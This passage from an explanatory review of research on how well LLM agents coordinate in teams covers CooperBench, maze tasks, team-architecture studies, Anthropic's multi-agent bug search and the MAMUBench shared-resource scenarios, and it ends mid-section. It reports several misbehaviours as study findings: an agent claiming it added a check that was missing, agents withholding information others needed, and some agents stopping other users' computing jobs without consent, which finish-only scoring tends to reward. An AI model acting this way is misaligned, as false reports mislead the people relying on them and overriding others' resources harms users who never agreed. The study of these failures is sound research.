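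The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines in one or two files, so one agent can easily keep track of both. On a bigger job, a team might benefit from its members working at the same time, but the score doesn't count that benefit. The comparison therefore measures what a pair loses by dividing the work, but not what it might gain.

All five models in the original experiment date from 2025. These are their success rates, calculated from the published counts:

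| Model | One agent | Two agents | Gap in percentage points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% | 20.2 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 21.3 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 22.2 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 8.3 | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 4.6% | 1.7 | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues report joint success of about 25% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, "around 50% lower" than the solo baseline, and an average drop of 30% across all models. The 50% and 30% must both be relative drops, because no model lost more than about 22 percentage points. The 50% figure roughly rounds the 42% and 45% in the table. The 30% is harder to reconcile with the counts, which give an average relative drop of 43%. The researchers' own calculation, which adjusts for task difficulty, gives 41%.

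The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. It was smaller on hard tasks partly because a solo agent nearly always fails them, so a pair can't do much worse. The smaller gap on easy tasks is more informative, because the solo agent succeeds often enough that a pair could do much worse. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents have more effort to spare for coordination when the programming is easy.

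They also tried larger teams on 46 tasks. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each extra agent adds a feature, as the benchmark's design implies. If two features both succeed 68.6% of the time and failures are independent, three would all succeed 57% of the time and four 47%. The actual rates were lower, so larger teams probably did coordinate less well, but the effect is smaller than the raw drop in success.

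### What the messages achieved

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but this did not raise their success rate. That finding depends partly on how CooperBench merges their work. The benchmark first tries an ordinary merge. If the result fails the tests, it tries keeping both versions wherever they conflict. If that also fails, it uses a small model that Khatua and colleagues trained to resolve trivial conflicts.

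With the ordinary merge alone, GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 13.9% of tasks without messages and 20.4% with them. After the other two steps, which repair clashes, both figures were 27.9%. The messages had helped GPT-5 agents avoid clashes that those steps could otherwise fix. On a project without automatic repair, a person would have to resolve those clashes, so messages might help more than CooperBench's final score reflects. MiniMax-M2, however, did slightly worse with messages even before the repairs.

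Pairs that included a plan in the first turn had merge conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for the others. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file names in their messages, and asked fewer questions relative to the plans they stated. Khatua and colleagues interpret frequent questions as a sign of trouble.

Khatua and colleagues distinguish spatial coordination, which means agreeing on who edits which lines, from semantic coordination, which means agreeing on what the code should do. The agents in the Jinja2 example managed only spatial coordination. The researchers attribute the failure to the models, but the prompt may have contributed. It told agents to prevent merge conflicts, give exact line ranges and "coordinate line-by-line", but not to agree on default values or on how the two features should behave together. Improving the prompt made only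 a marginal difference, but the revisions mostly concerned conflicts and status updates. A prompt that told agents to agree on behaviour would be a fairer test of whether they can.

### Why the pairs failed

To find the causes, the researchers read 50 failed joint runs and assigned each breakdown to one of three groups.

The largest category of failure, at 42%, was expectation, where one agent had clearly said what it was doing but the other carried on as if that work did not exist. In one run, an agent learned exactly where its partner would insert a block of code but still wrote its own part as though the block would not be there.

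Another 32% were failures of commitment, in which an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code.

The remaining 26% were failures of communication, such as a direct question about which approach to take that received no answer.

With only 50 runs, each share has a margin of error of 12 to 14 percentage points, so the order of the three groups is uncertain. The shares describe how coordination broke down, but they don't explain the whole failure rate. GPT-5 failed more than half the tasks on its own, so many of its pairs would probably have failed even with perfect teamwork.

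Khatua and colleagues suspect that ordinary training contributes to the failures of expectation. Developers train models to be wary of claims they can't verify, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. But an agent whose partner works on a separate copy has to rely on such claims. The experiment did not test this hypothesis. If it is right, giving agents access to each other's copies should help more than telling them to communicate better.

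Some successful pairs did work well together. They divided the work and both confirmed the division, or one partner fully described two options and let the other choose. The researchers conclude that the models are able to coordinate but don't do so reliably.

### Newer models and other ways of organising a pair

*Relic* (2026) later tested Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, on 47 CooperBench tasks. One agent working alone succeeded in 26, while two agents in the benchmark's standard arrangement succeeded in 13. A better model had therefore not closed the gap between solo and joint work.

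But two copies of the same model succeeded in 28 of the 47 when they worked in Relic, a system that organises agents as a lasting team. Each agent owned one feature, and neither was in charge. The difference between 28 and 26 is too small to show that the pair was better than the single agent. The difference from 13 is large, and since the model was the same, it must come from how Relic organised the agents' work.

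Relic succeeded on 79.1% of a larger set of 469 tasks. The best earlier system with two equal agents reached 59.1%, and the best with a lead agent reached 74.4%. These rates are not comparable with the 2025 ones because the researchers left out tasks they judged to be broken, which may have lowered both the solo and joint scores in the original results. The larger comparison also has no solo score, so the coordination gap can't be calculated from it.

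Davidson et al. and Khatua et al. call for training that rewards coordination. Relay inference and Relic reduced the loss without changing the models, which suggests that some of the loss comes from how a pair starts and organises its work. Any training method should therefore also have to outperform a good opening message or a better-organised team.

### How much of the gap is coordination

Part of the gap comes from dividing the information among agents, as the CooperBench example showed. Even agents with excellent social skills would have to put what they know into messages, which takes effort and can lose detail. A coordination gap therefore reflects both how well agents work together and the effort and lost detail involved in sharing information.

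The maze experiment partly addresses this problem with a second condition that removes the difficulty of combining two half-maps. But the solo agent in that condition reads exact copies of both halves, while each member of a pair knows its partner's half only from what the partner writes. The solo agent also plans its whole route and can review it, whereas a pair's move takes effect as soon as both agree. Any drop in performance from working in pairs therefore still includes the effects of transmitting the map, agreeing on moves and acting without a final review.

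A fourth condition could separate these causes. A program would send each agent an exact copy of its partner's half-map, and the two would still have to agree on every move. Suppose the invented model from earlier, which scored 0.85 with both half-maps and 0.55 as a pair, scored 0.75 in this condition. Then 0.20 of its 0.30 loss would come from communicating the map, and 0.10 from agreeing and moving step by step.

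Relay inference comes close to this condition, because an opening message like o3's gives the weak partner a clear transcription of the missing cells. The large improvement suggests that the weak pairs lost much of their score at this stage. That loss may still be partly a coordination failure, because recognising that a partner needs the map is part of coordinating with it. The weak models could presumably have copied out a 6×6 grid themselves, but many did not.

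Two GPT-5 agents score 0.99 under the same rules, so the rules can't make much of the loss unavoidable for a capable model. GPT-5 also lost very little in 8×8 and 10×10 mazes, while the other strong models tested in pairs did considerably worse in the larger mazes.

Yet GPT-5 lost 42% of its successes on CooperBench. A small gap in one kind of work is therefore a poor guide to the gap in another. In the maze, an agent can describe everything it knows in one message, and both agents approve every move. In CooperBench, they work apart for up to 100 actions each and find out at the end whether their code fits together. Davidson and colleagues guessed the gap would be wider in realistic work than in mazes, and this seems to be right for GPT-5.

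CooperBench lacks the middle condition that makes the maze results easier to interpret. Researchers could add it by showing both agents both feature descriptions and keeping everything else the same. In the Jinja2 task, Agent 2 could then have read the correct default itself. If most of the gap disappeared, the division of information would be its main cause, but if the gap remained, the more likely cause would be the agents' failure to keep track of each other's work.

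The household tasks in CoCoBench allow a rough version of this comparison. In the experiment described earlier, success fell when separate agents replaced the single planner, and letting those agents send messages recovered only about a quarter of the loss. In the main experiment, where one planner controlled all the robots, Chen and colleagues found that average success fell from 48.8% with two robots to 43.1% with four. Neither split information nor poor messages can explain that decline. Some of the difficulty of teamwork lies in scheduling more actions, however well the agents communicate.

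A gap can also arise because agents don't help each other. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), researchers asked agents to maximise the group's revenue in a setting where sharing information neither helped nor hurt the sender. Some widely used models withheld information that others needed. When the researchers automated the sharing, the same models performed almost perfectly, so they had understood the task. A small bonus for sending information improved their results. Other models did not know how to proceed and needed explicit instructions. The agents in this study had no reason to withhold information, and neither do agents in the maze experiment or CooperBench. A gap in a game with shared goals may therefore include a failure to cooperate, and automating the exchange of information is a practical way to check.

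The claim that coordination is a distinct ability is harder to establish. In its favour, Davidson and colleagues point out that o3 and GPT-4.1 mini can both solve the mazes alone but get very different results in pairs. On CooperBench, MiniMax-M2 programmed better than either Qwen model but kept a smaller share of its solo performance in joint work. But the weaker Qwen model's high retention is poor evidence because it comes from only 41 solo successes and 30 joint ones.

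The comparison of o3 and GPT-4.1 mini has a different weakness. A 6×6 maze is too easy to distinguish strong solo models from one another. When models worked alone on larger mazes split into two half-maps, most scores fell sharply, but o3 still did well at 12×12. Its success in pairs may therefore reflect a general advantage that doesn't show up on the small maze. A better test would match models by their solo scores on mazes hard enough to separate them, then compare how they perform in pairs. Wide differences between the matched models' pair scores would be much stronger evidence that coordination is a separate ability.

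## Treating coordination as a property of the whole system

Even if two models had equal solo scores, a difference in their pair scores would apply only to the setup in which they were tested. Relic more than doubled the success of Claude Opus 4.6 pairs on CooperBench without changing the model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro teams did much worse in ALEM without messages. Some researchers therefore treat a coordination score as a measurement of the whole system, of which the model is one part.

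On this view, the score is a function S(m, h, t, b) of the model m, the harness h, the team structure t and the compute budget b, which limits how much text the agents may produce or how many turns they may take. A benchmark result is the value of S for one combination of these four.

The case for treating the whole system as the unit of evaluation is strongest where its four parts interact, so that a new harness or team structure changes the order of the models or the gaps between their scores. If a better harness instead added ten points to every model's score, researchers could pick any harness and still rank the models correctly.

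### The task and the team structure

Researchers at Google and MIT varied the model, the team structure and the task together. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five architectures:

- a single agent;
- an independent team, whose members work separately while a program joins their outputs without comparing them;
- a centralised team, in which a lead agent, the orchestrator, hands out the work and checks the results;
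- a decentralised team, whose members all exchange messages in rounds of debate;
- a hybrid team, which has an orchestrator and also lets the other agents message each other.

They ran these with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all now at least a year old, on six benchmarks. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, so the current version of the study has 260 configurations. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's success rate.

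| Job | One agent | Best team | Best team's change | Worst team's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
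| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change across all the teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, but that figure doesn't describe any of these tasks well. The logs contain a possible explanation for the large differences in results. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the item. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting needed doing. In financial analysis, three agents could examine regulatory news, company filings and operations at the same time, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

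The models also responded differently to the same structure. In financial analysis, single agents averaged 28.0% with both Google's and Anthropic's models, but in centralised teams Google's models reached 74.0% and Anthropic's 63.6%. Testing only single agents would have missed this difference. Some of the ten-point gap may be chance, since each configuration was tested on 50 to 100 problems, but this kind of interaction between model and structure is what we would expect if coordination is a property of the whole system.

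### Predicting which team will do best

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that estimates a system's success rate from the model's general capability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score, and measures of coordination such as the number of extra turns. They tested it on configurations they hadn't used to fit it.

The regression accounted for about 37% of the variation in success (a cross-validated R² of 0.373), or 41% with capability measured by the models' own single-agent results. It was better at choosing between architectures, picking the best one in 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a rule based only on the model's capability.

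The coordination measures contributed little to the estimates of success. A simpler equation with only capability, tools and number of agents already reached an R² of 0.360. One reason may be that Kim and colleagues used a single value of each coordination measure for each architecture on all six benchmarks, so the equation could not account for how well a team coordinated on a particular job. The held-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and when the researchers left out a whole benchmark, they had difficulty predicting its success rates. The 87% therefore applies to new configurations on these benchmarks and may not hold for other kinds of work.

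The study also gives a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This held in 15 of 16 cases on the software and command-line benchmarks, but on office tasks the decentralised team did slightly better even though the single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time. The regression term for this rule was also no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for having only six benchmarks.

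### Equal budgets

Kim and colleagues tried to give teams and single agents the same budget, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial (a token is a word or part of a word), but their figures don't quite fit equal token use. Single agents succeeded in 46.6% of trials and hybrid teams in 45.2%, so if both used the same number of tokens, their successes per token should be almost equal. Kim and colleagues report that hybrid teams had only a fifth as many successes per token. These teams took 44.3 turns on average, against 7.2 for a single agent, and the budget probably didn't count some of the text they exchanged.

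Tran and Kiela (2026), at Stanford, focused their experiment on the token budget in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They gave one agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning, before it answers. The questions required linking several facts, such as which river runs through the birthplace of a film's director.

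They begin with an argument from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that members of a team pass on. Since the agents write M on the basis of C,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I, the mutual information, is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any. An ideal single agent therefore can't do worse than the team, because it could write the same messages to itself and answer from those alone.

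Real models aren't ideal readers and may overlook half of a long document. The argument also assumes that C is fixed. If agents use tools to gather different information in parallel, the team may have information that the single agent never read. Tran and Kiela's agents had no tools, so their experiment doesn't cover that case.

The table gives average accuracy across four models and two sets of questions. In the sequential team, each agent does one step and passes its result on. In the debate team, two agents answer independently, then criticise each other's answers, and a third agent decides the final answer.

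| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams won at 100 tokens, where no system had room for useful reasoning. With Qwen3-30B and a 1,000-token limit, the single agent beat a sequential team when the researchers masked 30% of the text or replaced it with random words, but the team won when they did this to 70%. Passing the work through several steps may have helped separate the remaining facts from the noise. The single agent kept its lead when the researchers added irrelevant sentences instead. Debate teams running Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes scored higher than the single agent, but the differences were within the margin of error.

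With the same limit of 1,000 tokens, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent wrote about 260 tokens of visible reasoning per question, while the sequential team wrote about 530. This makes the single agent's lead more impressive, but it also means the comparison doesn't hold token use equal.

The team also solved some questions that the single agent missed. Of 1,175 questions, both systems got 265 right, only the single agent got another 124 right, and only the team got another 72 right. Choosing the better system for each question would have raised accuracy from the single agent's 33% to 39%. Average accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a team is useful as a second opinion.

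### A search by 45 agents

Searching software for security flaws is easier to divide among agents than answering a single question. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) compares two ways of organising such a search with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. In the first, 45 agents received the same prompt and 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. In the second, independent agents each searched a part of the code chosen in advance.

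The coordinating agents found 266 flaws in 27 million tokens, or about 9.9 per million. The independent agents found 21 in 6.5 million, or about 3.2 per million. This looks like a threefold advantage for coordination.

But the independent agents were told to look only in each project's core code, and roughly half of the coordinating agents' finds were elsewhere. Excluding those leaves about 133, or 4.9 per million tokens. Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable on this basis. The coordinating agents' rate is still higher, but the independent agents' rate is based on only 21 finds, so by chance alone its true value could be anywhere from about 2 to 5 per million.

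Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from where the agents could search. The agents on the forum built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which may have helped, but this comparison can't show by how much. A better control would let the same number of agents search anywhere without a forum.

Only 12 flaws turned up with both methods. The coordinating agents missed nine flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. As with the Stanford questions, the two systems solved partly different sets of problems.

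### Milestones and useful effort

Success rates and token counts give little idea of how a team reached its result. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MultiAgentBench*, divided each job into milestones and had a language model record which agents contributed to each one. If agent j contributed to nⱼ of M milestones, and there are N agents, the team's score is

KPI = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) / (N × M).

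This formula penalises a clean division of labour. Suppose a job has ten milestones and only one agent works on each. A team of two scores 10/(2 × 10) = 0.5, and a team of five scores 10/(5 × 10) = 0.2, even if it finishes sooner. Only a team in which everyone contributes to every milestone can score 1. Zhu and colleagues found that the score fell as they raised the number of agents from one to seven. They attribute this to the difficulty of working in a larger group, but the formula may account for some of it.

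They also compared four team structures on a research task. In a star, one planner instructs everyone. In a tree, planners work under other planners. In a chain, each agent passes its decision to the next, and in a graph the agents communicate directly. The graph gave the best results, and the tree gave the worst while using many tokens.

A language model separately scored the agents' coordination by rating their communication and planning. In a Minecraft building task, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coordination score of the five models, 75 out of 100, and the lowest task score, 0.21 out of 100. Agents can evidently produce good plans and polite messages while building almost nothing. The models are old, but the problem applies to any rating that depends on how well agents seem to work together.

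*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures what share of a team's actions helped bring about the result. The benchmark has 100 tasks in an online role-playing game, for teams of 3 to 20 agents with different skills. To calculate the score, called causal collaboration effectiveness, a language model starts from the action that completed the task and works backwards through the log, round by round, marking each earlier action that made a marked action possible. The score is the fraction of all actions that are marked.

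In an invented example, a woodworker has to craft a staff from a log and a gem. The woodworker acts last in each round, and the useful actions are in bold:

| Round | Lumberjack | Miner | Woodworker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Cuts a log** | **Mines a gem** | Asks where the others are |
| 2 | **Gives the log to the woodworker** | Mines a second gem | Waits |
| 3 | Cuts a second log | **Gives the gem to the woodworker** | Asks for the log it already has |
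| 4 | Explores | Explores | **Crafts the staff** |

The causal graph has two branches that meet at the final action:

cut log → give log → **craft staff** ← give gem ← mine gem

Five of the 12 actions are in the graph, so the score is about 42%. In a real run that Shu and colleagues describe, 12 of 27 actions (44%) contributed.

A person who checked 84 of the model's judgements agreed with 82% of them, and the ranking of the four main models stayed the same with three different judges. The average scores count failed tasks as zero, so they reflect how often a model fails as well as how much effort it wastes. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, averaged 0.320, and Shu and colleagues conclude that less than a third of its actions contributed to success. But Gemini failed 48% of its tasks, and in the runs that succeeded, about 61% of its actions contributed. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded less often,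 but 65% of its actions contributed when it did.

The measure also can't distinguish a team in which everyone wastes half their actions from one in which half the members do all the work. And it counts sensible precautions, such as mining a spare gem, as waste if nobody needs them.

### Speed and dependence

A team may be worth the compute it uses because it finishes sooner. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, argues that reporting only a success rate favors systems that use more compute, since a team that makes more attempts may look the same as one that divides the work well. Zhang proposes also reporting parallelism efficiency, the time one agent takes divided by the time the team takes. If one agent needs 60 minutes and a team of five needs 20, the parallelism efficiency is 3. Computer scientists usually call this ratio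 the speedup and divide it by the number of workers to get the efficiency, which is 0.6 in this example. Zhang also recommends reporting the share of tokens that agents spend on messages and on managing each other.

Another way to look past the final result is to test whether the agents' actions depend on each other at all. For two agents with actions A and B, the mutual information is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

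In the earlier example of a mine with an east and a west block, the mutual information between the agents' choices is zero if each chooses independently at random. If each goes east half the time but they always match, it is one bit. If both always go east out of habit, they still match, but the mutual information is zero because neither agent's choice varies. The measure can therefore distinguish a fixed shared preference from actions that change together, but it can't show why they change together. For example, two agents that respond to the same signal may have high mutual information without taking each other into account.

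Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, developed a test for synergy, a more demanding kind of dependence in which the agents' behaviour jointly carries information that no single agent's behaviour carries. His agents could not send messages; each guessed a number, trying to make the group's total match a hidden target, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

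With a plain prompt, the groups showed synergy over time but little alignment between agents. When Riedl gave each agent a persona, the agents began to differ from one another in stable ways. When he also told them to think about what the others might do, their guesses became complementary. Changing the prompts alone changed the group's collective behavior, which supports the system view. But agents can depend on one another and still fail the task, so a test for dependence has to accompany a task score.

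### Classifying failures

Reading logs can show which part of a system to change. Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed a taxonomy of 14 failure modes from the logs of several multi-agent systems. It has three groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Specification | An agent disregards the task or its role, repeats steps, or doesn't know when to stop |
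| Misalignment between agents | An agent withholds information, ignores a partner's input, or fails to ask for clarification |
| Verification | The team stops too early, skips the final check, or checks incorrectly |

Annotators using the taxonomy agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The three causes that Khatua and colleagues found in CooperBench fall mostly in the middle group. The last group includes the failure in Silo-Bench where some agents answered before they had all the data.

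Kim and colleagues built on this taxonomy and found that failures varied with the team's structure. The rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, was 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones. Centralised teams also left out earlier information less often than single agents did.

A failure label describes where a run went wrong, which may not be the cause. If no agent checked the final answer, the model may have skipped the check, or the harness may not have assigned it to any agent. To find out, a researcher has to change either the model or the harness and run the task again.

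### What belongs to the model

Defenders of model rankings can reasonably reply to the system view that if models score differently with the same harness, part of the score must be due to the model.

Shu and colleagues gave their four main models identical prompts and tools, and success ranged from 20.0% for DeepSeek R1-70B to 52.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. That 32-point spread is about as large as the effect of changing the harness, since withholding the game's documentation from Gemini lowered its success rate by 25 points on a smaller set of tasks. But the spread between models could reflect how well they play the game as much as how well they coordinate.

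In another Anthropic experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game together. Their behavior varied greatly by model but little across three prompts, one of which appointed a chief executive. Teams of 80 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but abandoned most of them, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts by rarely working on the same files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on the same files and got most of their changes accepted. All the games were bad, regardless of how the agents coordinated.

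A second experiment controls for competence, which the maze experiment did not. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, whichever model it ran. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. The task, the harness and the solo scores were much the same across models, so the difference must come largely from how each model shares and weighs information in a group.

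The reply therefore refutes the claim that coordination belongs only to the system, but it does not justify giving each model a single score. Suppose model A scores 60, 50 and 40 under three harnesses and model B scores 45 under all of them. A has the better average, 50 against 45, but B is the better choice for anyone who uses the third harness. A fair summary would give the average and range over a named set of harnesses.

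A fixed harness can also favour one model. Shu and colleagues revised their tasks and set the number of rounds for each one after pilot runs with two language models. Models that work at a similar pace to those two may have an advantage.

### What a report should disclose

Two coordination scores are comparable if the systems differ only in the part under study. To check this, a reader needs to know:

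- **The model and its settings**, including the version, the reasoning effort and whether all the agents run the same model.
- **The harness**, including the full prompts, the tools, what each agent can see, when messages arrive and how the harness combines or repairs the agents' work. CooperBench's automatic repairs hid the benefit of messages to GPT-5.
- **The team**, including the number of agents, their roles, who can message whom and whether the team can add members during a run.
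- **The budget**, as both the limit and the amount used, with messages and planning included. Turns and elapsed time matter as well as tokens.
- **The baseline**, with the information, search area and budget that the single agent or uncoordinated group received.
- **The tasks and scoring**, including which tasks the researchers left out, how many runs they did, the margin of error and how failed runs count towards each average.

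A single-agent baseline can mislead when the agent gets fewer actions than the team, as in AgentWorld. One agent that held every role and item succeeded in 28.6% of tasks, compared with 52.0% for teams, and Shu and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks need several agents. But each agent takes one action per round, so a team of ten gets ten times as many actions as a single agent. The 28.6% also appears to come from a subset of 35 tasks and the 52.0% from all 100, although teams scored a similar 54.3% on a subset of that size. A single agent with as many actions as the team would be a fairer test.

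Zhang recommends that researchers also publish a structured log of each run, recording every message, tool call, handover and decision to stop. Other researchers could then calculate a new measure, such as the share of useful actions, from old runs without paying to repeat them.

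## Testing agents that serve different people in shared environments

The teams described so far each had one job, and the experimenter could give every agent the same goal, plan or leader. Agents that belong to different people often have no common goal, plan or leader, yet they increasingly share shopping carts, calendars and codebases. Paliskara and colleagues note that several people's agents can already add food to one group order on the delivery service DoorDash, and that Slack has opened team channels to coding agents from different companies. They also cite a projection that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, will write at least 20% of daily code changes on GitHub by the end of 2026.

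Some researchers want tests to reproduce these conditions because they expect them to cause the worst failures. When agents have different owners, each can serve its own user well while the group does badly. When they share a budget or a calendar, one agent can use up what another needs. Over several hours, resources wasted early can't be recovered, and small conflicts have time to grow. Without an agreed leader, no agent is responsible for deciding who goes first. Maze and sorting tasks include none of these conditions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* similarly argues that a group may lack safety properties that each member has, and may have dangerous capabilities that no member has alone. Testing each member separately could therefore miss both problems.

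### One agent for everyone or one agent each

*Worse Together*, a study by Paliskara and colleagues, compares three ways for agents to serve users who have no common goal but share a resource that can't satisfy everybody. A coordinator is a single agent that serves every user. In a peer-to-peer team, each user has a separate agent, and the agents can message one another. A silent team also has one agent per user, but the agents can't message one another.

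The study has 77 scenarios in four environments, and most scenarios ran 20 times per arrangement. The five models were two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra) and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, though only the Claude models ran in all four environments. The researchers have released three of the environments, with 74 scenarios, as a benchmark called MAMUBench. These are the Claude results:

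| Environment | Score | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 peer-to-peer team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 peer-to-peer team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (25 scenarios) | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue (3) | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic (24) | Urgent patients booked in time, with any displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
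| Group orders and bookings (25) | Runs that honoured one user's special request | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

The scores measure different things, so a larger gap in one row doesn't mean coordination is worse there. But the coordinator did better in every row, for different reasons.

### A shared computing budget

In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers each ask an agent to manage overnight computing jobs. In one scenario with four users, the jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million. Nadia has 40 jobs whose results will decide whether a product launches. Viktor wants ten experiments for a paper, and the later ones add less than the first few. Omar has 40 routine checks, and Rosa has a two-stage build that can wait until Friday. Each agent reads only its own user's message, but a dashboard shows every agent all the jobs and how many tokens each job has used.

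Every job starts automatically within 25 minutes and needs about 15 hours. At their planned speeds, the jobs together use about 320,000 tokens a minute, so if nobody intervenes, the budget runs out after a little over five hours, before any job finishes. The budget would cover all of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's, which need 99 million tokens in total, but an agent has to stop the other jobs early.

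Without messages, teams reached 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5, close to what they would get by doing nothing. Messages raised this to 30% and 12%, less than half of what the coordinators achieved. Part of that gap comes from dividing the information among agents, as in CooperBench. The coordinator's opening message lists all the requests together, while the team's agents have to ask one another about them.

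Many agents never acted. In teams of four, 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents and 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took some action. In teams of sixteen, only 25% and 10% did. In 96% of the sixteen-agent runs with GPT-5.6 Terra, no agent acted on any job during the last third of the night. The large teams had different scenarios from the small ones, so size may not be the only cause of the drop. Still, Paliskara and colleagues found that in large teams, low participation, late starts and tokens spent on unfinished jobs were all associated with lower scores.

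Some of the agents that did act stopped other users' jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a benchmark that counted only finished work would tend to reward it. These counts depend on Claude Sonnet 5's judgement of who had consented, which the researchers did not check against human judgement.

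To test whether the teams needed an agent to set priorities, the researchers added a lead with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. Teams with a lead outscored the leaderless team in every version and at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value per unit of resource, teams with four and eight users outscored the coordinator.

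That last comparison favours the lead. The lead was told to spend the budget where it would do "the most good per token" and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told to do its best for everyone. A coordinator with the lead's instructions might do just as well. Technical errors also removed 121 of Sonnet 5's 200 four-user runs with a lead that ranked by value and had sole control, which makes its results less certain.

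### A queue for merging code

The merge queue poses a similar problem in software development. Four agents each have to repair a proposed change to a shared project and merge it before a release. Each change must first pass automated tests, which run on one or two machines that the agents share. In the hardest scenario, testing all four changes takes 130 minutes on a single machine, but only 105 are available. The best plan is to drop the least important change, which adds an option for a tutorial later that month.

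All the agents had written instructions to merge the most valuable set and let the least critical change slip. The coordinators merged nearly every pair of changes in order of value (97–100%), but the teams managed this for only 19–49% of pairs. The researchers tried several remedies, with these results in the hardest scenario:

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
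| Peer-to-peer team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team that knows the correct order | 97% | 67% |
| Team that knows the order and must drop the last change | 83% | 95% |
| Team with a charter to agree on an order early | 81% | 58% |
| Team with the charter and a definition of value | 100% | 59% |

Appointing a lead without guidance made things worse. Telling the agents the correct order helped, but that order was most of the answer, and the coordinator had not received it.

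The last row is more informative. Its text defined value as the harm the user had described if the change missed the release, divided by the minutes of testing the change still needed. Opus 5 agents could evidently work out the order once they knew what to rank by. The same text also included an instruction not to argue for moving their own user's change down the list, which suggests that some agents had been too accommodating rather than too selfish. The text made almost no difference for Sonnet 5.

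The rows with the correct order or the definition of value come from only four or five runs each, so their exact figures are unreliable. The gap between 97% and 67% for the same instruction still suggests that a remedy developed on one model may fail on another.

### A clinic where silence helped

In the clinic environment, urgent patients call a clinic that has no free appointments. To get an urgent patient seen in time, an agent must give them a routine patient's appointment, then rebook and notify the routine patient. The team has 17 to 52 agents, one for each caller. They share a calendar and can leave notes on patients' records.

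Each medical problem comes in two versions. In one scenario, Dennis, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, needs a blood test today because he has just started an antibiotic that interacts with it. In the assembled version, he explains all this in one call. In the scattered version, he rings only to move next week's routine test. More than an hour later, his daughter rings a different agent about her inhaler and mentions the antibiotic in passing. An agent can recognise the emergency only if it connects the two calls.

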